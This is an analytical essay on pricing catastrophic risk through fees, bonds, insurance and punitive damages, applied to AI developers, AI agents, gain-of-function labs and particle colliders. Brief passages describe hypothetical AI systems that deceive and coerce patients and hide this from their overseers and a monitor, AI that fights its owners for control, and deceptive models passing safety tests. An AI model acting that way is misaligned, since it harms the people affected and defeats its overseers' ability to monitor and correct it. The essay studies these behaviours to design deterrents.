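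This bond gives a company a reason to prevent breaches, but also a reason to hide them. If the company cuts the chance of detection from 50% to 25%, its expected loss falls by half, although the danger is the same. For a similar reason, Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and Trout and colleagues describe companies burying the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A regulator could reduce the problem by taking only qB, or $116 billion in this example, from a company that reports its own breach. The company would then expect to lose the same amount whether or not it reported the breach, and a cautious company would prefer the certain loss to the risk of losing twice as much.

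### Added probability

The p in these formulas should be the increase in the chance of catastrophe caused by one particular act, training run or deployment. Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of extinction this century without a certain training run and a 2.001% chance with it. The run adds 1 in 100,000, so its expected harm is $1.16 trillion. Charging the developer for the whole 2.001% would cost it $2.33 quadrillion, almost all of it for risks the developer could not reduce by being careful, such as asteroids, pandemics and other companies' models.

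In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil says he wants juries to estimate the risk of the specific system that a company trained and deployed, not the chance that AI in general will cause extinction.

A charge on added probability has no cutoff, so it avoids the loophole in the space launch rule. A developer with a thousand licenses that each add a 1-in-20-million chance of extinction would pay $5.8 billion for each. Dividing its work into smaller pieces would not reduce the total charge.

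Competition makes added probability harder to define. Suppose two developers are about to release models, and a release by either or both creates the same one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Each can truthfully say that its release adds no risk, because the other will release its model anyway. If the regulator accepts this argument, neither developer pays for an expected harm of $116 billion. The regulator would do better to compare the two releases with a world in which neither happens, and to divide the charge between the developers.

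A company can also raise the risk through its effect on rivals. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by releasing a harmful system too early. He thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. A fee on added probability could include this effect in principle, though the regulator would have to predict how other companies would react.

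Some acts reduce the risk. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing a model with powerful hacking abilities might help people defend computer systems more than it helps attackers. If publishing the model lowered the chance of catastrophe, the added probability would be negative, and by the same logic the government would owe the developer money.

### An AI agent with $1 million

Suppose an AI agent has earned $1 million and wants to run a program on outside servers. The regulator estimates that doing so would add a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. The table gives the fee for this and for riskier acts, using the American and world-average prices per death.

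| Added probability | Fee if H is $116 quadrillion | Fee if H is $22 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | $116,000 | $22,000 |
| 1 in 100 billion | $1.16 million | $220,000 |
| 1 in a billion | $116 million | $22 million |
| 1 in a million | $116 billion | $22 billion |

At the American price, the agent's $1 million covers a total added probability of

$1 million ÷ $116 quadrillion = about 9 in a trillion

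It could pay for at most eight acts that each carry a one-in-a-trillion risk. At the world-average price, it could cover a total risk of about 45 in a trillion.

Even these tiny probabilities would rule out most ordinary work. If a task pays $500, the fee exceeds the payment unless the added probability of extinction is below about 4 in a quadrillion. But a regulator couldn't safely ignore such small risks, because agents can act so often. If a million agents each performed a thousand acts a year, and each act carried a one in a trillion risk, together they would add about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year. Their fees would total $116 trillion a year, nearly as much as annual world output.

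The fee also has to cover smaller disasters, which are probably more likely. If the same program has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing a million people, that adds $142,000 to the $116,000 for extinction. The agent could then afford only three such acts.

The agent could reuse the money it posted as a bond for breaches, because it would get the bond back if it broke no rules. But the bond would have to be larger than the fee. If a breach had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending in extinction and inspectors caught 10% of breaches, the bond would be $1.16 million, which is more than the agent has.

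### Charging laboratories for dangerous experiments

Some biologists alter viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, such as by helping them spread more easily. According to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, supporters of such experiments on H5N1 influenza say the work is needed to understand pandemics, while opponents fear that an accident or misuse could start one. A review for the US government quantified some of the risks but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could calculate the net benefit.

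*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposes that the cost of a research grant include an independent estimate of the damage expected from the research. Scientists who award grants already weigh uncertain benefits against cost, and under this proposal they would use the full cost.

Suppose two projects each need $1 million, and one of them has a 1-in-100-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 100 million people. At the world-average price per death, the pandemic would cost $270 trillion, so the expected damage is $2.7 million. Adding that to the dangerous project's cost brings it to $3.7 million, and the reviewers should fund it only if they expect it to be 3.7 times as valuable as the safe one. Its scientists also have a reason to look for a safer method.

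Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that the government could raise research budgets to make up for the new charge. This wouldn't remove the incentive, because funders could spend the extra money on safe projects instead.

They consider two ways to collect the charge. In the first, a public body estimates the risk and the laboratory pays the expected damage to the agencies that would have to respond to a pandemic. This covers theft and misuse as well as accidents, even if nobody could later trace the outbreak to a laboratory. But the estimates could become political, because the public body loses no money if they are wrong. In the second, the laboratory is strictly liable for accidents and must buy insurance, so an insurer estimates the risk with its own money at stake.

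The two methods would lead to very different charges. Because no insurer could survive a bad pandemic, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would cap liability for the whole industry. They think a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. But if the cap were $20 billion, the expected claim from the dangerous project would be only

0.00000001 × $20 billion = $200

The public fee for the same project would be $2.7 million. In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke favors allowing risky pandemic research only if private insurers will cover it. That rule would effectively ban the research if the insurance had to cover the whole harm, but would add only a trivial expense if it had to cover no more than insurers can pay.

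Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn against penalizing laboratories that promptly report accidents and near misses. An upfront fee avoids this as long as the regulator doesn't raise it for the laboratories that report most honestly.

### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes that governments insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge a fee for each training run. The insurance would be compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a survey. In return for the fee, the government would take over the developer's liability for those disasters. Trout notes that the fee is also a kind of Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others.

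If extinction is valued at $116 quadrillion, the fee for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be $116 billion. Anthropic's estimated cash would cover a risk of about two in a million, and all the personal wealth in the world would cover a risk of about 0.45%. The fee would therefore stop any run that experts considered seriously dangerous. If the estimate is right, stopping those runs would be correct, since few projects could be worth so much.

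A fee makes a company more careful only if extra care lowers the fee. Trout criticizes the fees that the American government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity. The government calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more safely.

His own proposal could have the same flaw. He recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the training method uses it, and in his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If experts answer only for models of a certain size, a developer that makes its own model safer will lower the fee slightly for everyone and gain little itself. To reward that developer, the survey would have to cover its particular model and precautions.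 The flaw matters more because the developer would no longer be liable for the disasters the program covers.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many contributors. Under this formula, called quadratic financing, the project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets

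(4 × √$1,000,000)² = $16 million

so the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. This encourages companies to pay for research that benefits them all, but a developer that posed as four separate contributors could collect the same $12 million, so the government would have to check for fraud.

### Damages after a near miss

Weil prefers to make companies pay through the courts, after harm occurs. He thinks a tax suits carbon dioxide because every ton does the same damage, and victims could hardly trace their losses to one polluter. With AI, he expects that it will be hard to tell in advance how dangerous a model is, but that people harmed by it can often identify the system and its developer. The Institute for Law & AI adds that imposing large upfront costs requires broad agreement about the size of the risk, whereas courts can wait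 until they know more facts.

Nobody can sue after an extinction, so Weil would make companies pay after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In his example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion:

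0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The company pays this $2 billion as punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Each patient receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A victim's share of the punitive damages is

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for a court to make anyone pay for.
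- **Cₚ/Cₜ** is the victim's compensation as a share of all the smaller harm the company expected to cause.
- **Eₚ/Eₐ** measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophe, compared with the average injury. E is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth.

Suppose N is $2 billion. A system causes $5 million of harm by deceiving patients, with an E of 1, and another $5 million through billing errors, with an E of 0.2. The average E is 0.6. The deceived patients receive about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the people with wrong bills receive about $333 million. The company therefore has the strongest reason to prevent the accidents that resemble the catastrophe.

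The size of the award depends on whether Cₜ means the harm expected beforehand or the harm that occurred. If the system had a 10% chance of injuring the patients, the expected harm to them was $1 million, and the formula gives punitive damages of $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, as it should. Weil also suggests that courts can use the harm that occurred, but the award is then $2 billion and its expected cost only $200 million. Courts should therefore use the harm expected beforehand. This amounts to dividing the $2 billion by the chance of a near miss, just as a bond for breaches divides the expected harm by the chance of detection. The award can then quickly exceed what a company can pay. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the award would be $200 billion.

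Trout has four objections to near-miss damages. Weil responds to similar objections, though not to Trout directly.

- **The law.** Trout calls the damages unprecedented and thinks they may violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil admits that courts now require malice or recklessness, and that they resist awards many times larger than the compensation, but he says legislatures could change the rules. A legislature can't override the Constitution, however. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation.
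- **Too few near misses.** Trout doubts that courts will find enough smaller harms that are related to the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning, or if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents leaves the large risk unchanged. He sees no strong reason to expect either.
- **Unreliable estimates.** Trout expects courts to produce inconsistent estimates that leave out much of the available information. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk needs an estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He also says in the AXRP interview that random errors matter little, since companies respond to the damages they expect on average.
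- **A weak signal.** Trout thinks companies might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safety. This is plausible when $2 billion is at stake, but companies could also spend money lobbying the agency that sets Trout's fee.

Weil's answer about the jury's knowledge is weaker than it looks. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says the jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have judged it when the company trained or deployed the system. The jury can use the accident as evidence of what the company should have known, but it isn't supposed to raise its estimate merely because the accident happened.

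### A formula for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, and that companies with a strong reason to avoid the near misses would also work to avoid the disaster. He would make them strictly liable and require insurance. If victims suffer harm A, the damages are

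D = (M + A) × Fᴺ

Lawmakers choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that helped cause the harm. The eight signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, a large change in the system's values and fighting its owners for control. The table uses an M of $10 million, an F of 3 and $1 million of harm to victims.

| Warning signs | Damages |
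|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million |
| 2 | $99 million |
| 4 | $891 million |
| 6 | $8 billion |
| 8 | $72 billion |

Juries wouldn't have to estimate the chance of extinction or put a price on it, but the damages may be far from the expected harm. In the AXRP interview, Weil objects that the formula gives all eight signs equal weight and that many of them are matters of degree. A jury that counted one more sign would triple the award.

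Large awards also give people a reason to become victims. Someone who could collect $20 million for a $100,000 injury might provoke an AI system into causing one. Hanson later suggested sending part of the money to a much broader group, which would reduce that temptation.

In a LessWrong reply, also called *Foom Liability*, the writer at first read the plan as a near-total ban on developing the most advanced AI, but came to prefer the plan to a ban or pause. The writer suggested requiring the most ambitious developers to insure $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The upper figure is five times what Trout thinks any company can insure.

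### Stakes large enough to outweigh the gain

Hanson has also proposed fine-insured bounties. Under this system, people must carry insurance that pays their fines, and a private bounty hunter who proves an offense collects the money. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* gives the rule for the fine as expected harm divided by the probability of detection, the same formula as for a breach bond. Using $10 million a life and 8.2 billion people, the site calculates the expected harm from an act with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction:

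0.000001 × 8.2 billion × $10 million = $82 billion

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $8.2 trillion. These figures assume that every offender is caught. If bounty hunters caught half of them, the fines would be twice as large.

Extinction Bounties considers even $82 billion far too much to impose on people or companies and argues that a much smaller fine would work. A talented young researcher with many other well-paid job options wouldn't join a project developing forbidden AI models if she expected a $1 million fine almost every day. This applies the earlier rule that a stake deters a violation if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. The researcher gains only the difference between this job and her next-best one, which may be a tiny fraction of the expected harm.

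A company might treat a single $1 million fine as the price of several more months' work. The site would therefore let bounty hunters claim again if the work continued, perhaps at $1 million per person per day. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that comes to $365 billion a year.

The argument is convincing for people who choose to break a rule and have something to lose, but it doesn't work for accidents. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer $10 million and inspectors catch half of all violations. A $25 million bond is enough to make the developer run the test. But the developer's system also has a 10% yearly chance of breaching containment by accident, and each breach causes $1 billion of expected harm. A $5 million precaution would halve that chance.

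| | Bond sized to the gain | Bond sized to expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the bond | $25 million | $2 billion |
| Expected yearly loss from accidents | $1.25 million | $100 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $625,000 | $50 million |

The precaution removes $50 million of expected harm a year, but the developer will buy it only if the bond is sized to that harm.

Some actors also don't respond to financial losses. *The Limits of Liability* (Weil, 2024) notes that government officials care more about political incentives than economic ones, so liability would have little effect on a nationalized AI company. Some AI agents may be equally indifferent to losing a bond.

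Developers who consider catastrophe impossible would ignore a bond that they could lose only in a catastrophe, but they would still respond to an upfront fee or to a bond that they could lose for breaking a rule. In the AXRP interview, Weil proposes making insurance compulsory, so that these developers would have to convince an insurer that takes the risk seriously.

When the potential gain is very large, the required bond is nearly as unaffordable as one sized to expected harm. Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion, so if the project breaks a rule and inspectors catch half of all violations, the bond has to exceed $100 billion.

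Weil says this gamble has a negative expected value for the world, but that depends on H. If H is $116 quadrillion, the expected harm is $116 billion, more than twice the company's expected gain. If H is $22 quadrillion, the expected harm is $22 billion, less than that gain, so a company charged a fee equal to the expected harm would pay it and go ahead. A bond of more than $100 billion would stop the same project if half of all violations were caught. A regulator who prefers that bond is therefore choosing to forbid the gamble rather than charge for its expected harm.

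## How errors in the probability carry into the bond

A fee or bond sized to expected harm equals the harm, H, multiplied by its probability, p. Nobody can measure p for a catastrophe that has never happened. Any error in p changes the charge in proportion, so a regulator who estimates p ten times too high will charge ten times too much.

### Two uncertain numbers multiplied

An error in H has the same effect. Suppose a regulator believes that p is between one in a billion and one in a million (a factor of 1,000) and that H is between $10 quadrillion and $100 quintillion (a factor of 10,000). The expected harm then has these limits:

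- Lowest: 10⁻⁹ × $10 quadrillion = $10 million.
- Highest: 10⁻⁶ × $100 quintillion = $100 trillion.

The limits differ by a factor of 10 million, or seven orders of magnitude, with three coming from p and four from H.

The expected harm reaches either limit only if both estimates are wrong in the same direction. To estimate the likely range, we can assume that p and H are independent and that each follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve for a number's order of magnitude. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the right value, the 90% range for the expected harm is √(3² + 4²) = 5 orders of magnitude wide. It runs from $100 million to $10 trillion, which is still a factor of 100,000.

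The median of this distribution is about $32 billion, but the mean is $14 trillion, above the top of the 90% range. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. Here σ is 3.5, so the mean is about 460 times the median. The mean is so high because values far above the median raise it much more than values far below the median lower it. A value 100 times the median is $3 trillion above it, while a value one-hundredth of the median is only $31 billion below it.

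A regulator who wants companies to bear the expected harm has to charge the mean. That charge will be too high about 96% of the time and much too low in the remaining cases. Anthropic's estimated $237 billion in cash would cover the median fee seven times over, but no company could pay the mean. Greater uncertainty about p also raises the charge. If the range for p widened to a factor of 10,000 around the same midpoint, the mean would rise to $80 trillion, even if nobody had found a new danger. Developers would therefore have good reason to fund research that narrows the range.

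### Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. In one version of a question about AI risk, the group asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group sent 19,874 invitations for that round, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening.

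The Forecasting Research Institute works with smaller panels that include superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments before giving their final forecasts. Its current panel, LEAP, answers repeated surveys, and *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered in May and June 2026 whether AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

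| Respondents | Event caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

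Estimates vary much more widely than the medians suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, three times the median. For 2024, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) gives quartiles of 1% and 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute also had 22 people who disagreed about the risk look for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

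The probability estimate depends heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same question that the 2023 researchers were asked. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less research.

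The wording can matter even more. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on whether people answered in percentages or odds and which examples they saw. The probability also has to be for the same harm that is being priced. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But *catastrophic* there includes financial losses above $100 billion, as *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* explains, so multiplying that 10% by the value of everyone's lives would be a mistake. The same applies to the AI Impacts figures, because people who lose control of their future may still be alive.

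Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written, including the published surveys, so their agreement is no reason to narrow the range for p.

### From the whole industry to one deployment

None of these figures is the added probability of a particular act. To get from one to the other, a regulator has to assume how many risky acts there will be and how the risk divides among them. If N acts each add the same independent risk a, and together they create a risk P, then

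a = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)

The table uses a P of 10% and values extinction at $116 quadrillion.

| Number of acts | Added probability of each | Fee for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training runs | 1 in 9,500 | $12 trillion |
| 1 million deployments | 1 in 9.5 million | $12 billion |
| 1 trillion agent tasks | 1 in 9.5 trillion | $12,000 |

The same survey answer therefore supports fees that differ by a factor of a billion, and nothing in the surveys helps to choose between the rows.

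The training runs are also unlikely to share the risk equally. If ten of the 1,000 runs carry 90% of the risk, each of those ten has about a 1 in 105 chance of causing the harm, and each of the others has about a 1 in 94,000 chance. A uniform fee would be about a ninetieth of the expected harm from each dangerous run and ten times the expected harm from each safer one. It would also give developers no reason to make a dangerous run safer.

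Forecasts may already account for the regulation they are supposed to inform. Some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a forecast is low because the forecaster expects strict bonds, a regulator can't use it to justify lenient ones. The difference between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios is closer to an added probability, because it compares two possible worlds, but it still reflects the progress of a whole industry.

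### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer could instead submit an engineering argument that its own system is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low figure from such an argument needs correcting. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), but the regulator needs

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

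Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall estimate is then about 1,000 times the reported one, and a more precise calculation wouldn't lower it.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Errors can also lie in the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

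The correction would greatly increase fees for AI agents. An act with a calculated one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction has a fee of $116,000. If the argument behind that figure has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is one in a million, the fee becomes $116 million. Charging that fee for every act that relies on the same argument would overstate the expected harm. The fees for a billion such acts would total $116 quadrillion, as if extinction were certain. But if the argument is flawed, it is flawed for all of them, so the total risk is only about 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm is $116 trillion.

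### The collider debate

Physicists faced this problem in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of strange matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, exist in a negatively charged form and come out of the collisions. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against these three conditions convincing.

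Two groups also used evidence from nature to set upper limits on the risk. Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for 4.5 billion years. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode. Both groups' limits depended on assumptions about how strangelets form and move.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied these limits by the world population of 6 billion. The last column below adds the American price per death.

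| Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths | At $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (Moon, most cautious assumptions) | 60,000 | $852 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 (Moon, intermediate) | 12,000 | $170 billion |
| 1 in 50 million (stars, main result) | 120 | $1.7 billion |
| 1 in 50 billion (Moon, least cautious) | 0.12 | $1.7 million |

Busza and colleagues first called a limit of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized such remarks, they withdrew them and stopped trying to say what limit would be acceptable. At the limiting risk found by Dar and colleagues, the expected number of catastrophes would reach one after 500 million years, yet they claimed that their result made it safe to run the collider for that long. Kent argued that a limit of 1 in 50 million, which allows for 120 expected deaths, was not enough on its own, because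 nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people.

Kent also compared the limits with British policy on radioactive waste, which aims to keep the yearly chance of an accident that kills about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to an accident that kills everyone alive requires a yearly risk below 10⁻¹⁵. Some officials preferred to compare the collider's risk with the chance that an asteroid causes extinction, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

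These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the actual risk may be zero. A fee set at the limit could therefore be $852 billion for a harmless experiment. But the limits could also be too low. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) describes properties of strangelets that would let them evade the evidence from the Moon and stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from stars. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

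The broader safety case turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Their corrected calculation still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was stronger because it had three arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped any that cosmic rays made, and it has survived. If black holes also lose their charge, dense stars would still trap them, and the survival of those stars rules out any that grow fast. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017)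 reports that Mangano, one of the physicists behind this analysis, spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

Ord and colleagues are less convincing about the other unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. They say that few people would claim to know it, yet they think it overly bold to put it below 0.15% for the Large Hadron Collider. But a safety argument can be flawed without the collider producing a black hole or a strangelet. If each of the three doubtful conditions for a strangelet disaster had an independent 1-in-100 chance, the risk after a failed argument would be at most one in a million. With a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument fails, the floor would be one in a billion, or six expected deaths. A regulator who wants to use the floor has to estimate both probabilities.

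### Asking experts for an honest number

Trout would set p for his fee on training runs with a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts how many others will choose each one. An answer earns the score

ln(actual share of respondents ÷ predicted share)

and there is a further reward for predicting well. Suppose 30% of respondents say that a training run has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, when everyone predicted 20%. They each score ln(1.5), or 0.41. The other 70%, whose answer was less common than the predicted 80%, score −0.13.

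The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who considers the risk high will expect more people to share that view than the rest of the group does. Her honest answer is therefore the one she should expect to be more common than the group predicts.

The payment doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens, so it rewards honesty rather than accuracy. A panel whose members all rely on the same flawed argument can earn high scores. Honesty also pays only if panelists expect most others to be honest. A secret bloc could agree on a false answer, make it more common than outsiders predicted, and collect the reward. Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and forbid participants from polling the experts just before the official survey.

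Developers have a stronger motive to lie, because they pay the fee. If five of 100 respondents are developers who answer zero when everyone else says one in a million, the average falls by 5%, which cuts a $116 billion fee by $5.8 billion. Trout suggests paying respondents much more, making a large majority of them independent experts, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The last option removes the motive to understate the probability, but a developer might then exaggerate it to raise its rivals' fees.

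Some employees of AI companies publicly give high estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Employees therefore don't always understate the risk, but no fee depended on these estimates.

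The regulator must also choose how to combine the experts' estimates. If 99 experts say one in a million and one says 10%, the mean is about 1 in 1,000, which raises the fee from the $116 billion implied by one in a million to $116 trillion. Using the median keeps the estimate at one in a million, which protects the survey from dishonest or eccentric answers but also excludes the warning of an expert who is the only one to have noticed a real danger.

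Forecasting panels avoid part of this problem because organizers can check some predictions. For example, the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Scores on such questions could show whose forecasts deserve more weight, though skill at predicting accidents may not carry over to predicting extinction. When panelists forecast each other's answers, reports should not present those forecasts as probabilities of the events themselves. *Introducing LEAP* did this, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected it after readers objected.

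### Safety tests as evidence

Tests have an advantage over surveys because they examine the particular model a developer wants to release. But they can't establish very low probabilities directly. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, and all of them must resemble real use.

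A test result can still change the estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would try to escape its owners' control. Such a model would pass a test 20% of the time, while a safe one would pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model would try to escape falls to about 0.2%. The developer's fee should also fall by a factor of nearly five if the rest of the estimate stays the same. A second test that a deceptive model could pass in the same way would justify a much smaller reduction.

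### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Many people object that a minuscule chance of an enormous harm shouldn't govern decisions. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger threatens an enormous harm unless his victim hands over some money. However unlikely the threat, he can make paying worthwhile by naming a larger harm. The collider gives a similar result, because at a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰, with Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives valued at $50,000 each, the expected harm is $50 quadrillion.

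*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Given the surveys, that is a fair answer for the industry as a whole, but a bond may apply to a single task with a one-in-a-trillion risk. In that case, the better answer is that agents perform enough tasks for such risks to add up, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to worry about the stranger's threat.

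Ord and colleagues consider whether their own argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A regulator should therefore ask how an act could lead to catastrophe before charging for it. This answer doesn't settle cases such as releasing a model that might help both attackers and defenders, where there are plausible mechanisms for both raising and lowering the risk.

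Limiting H removes most of the remaining difficulty. If H covers only people now alive, it is $116 quadrillion, and the fee for a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of that harm is $1.16. Nobody can then raise the fee by imagining a larger future population.
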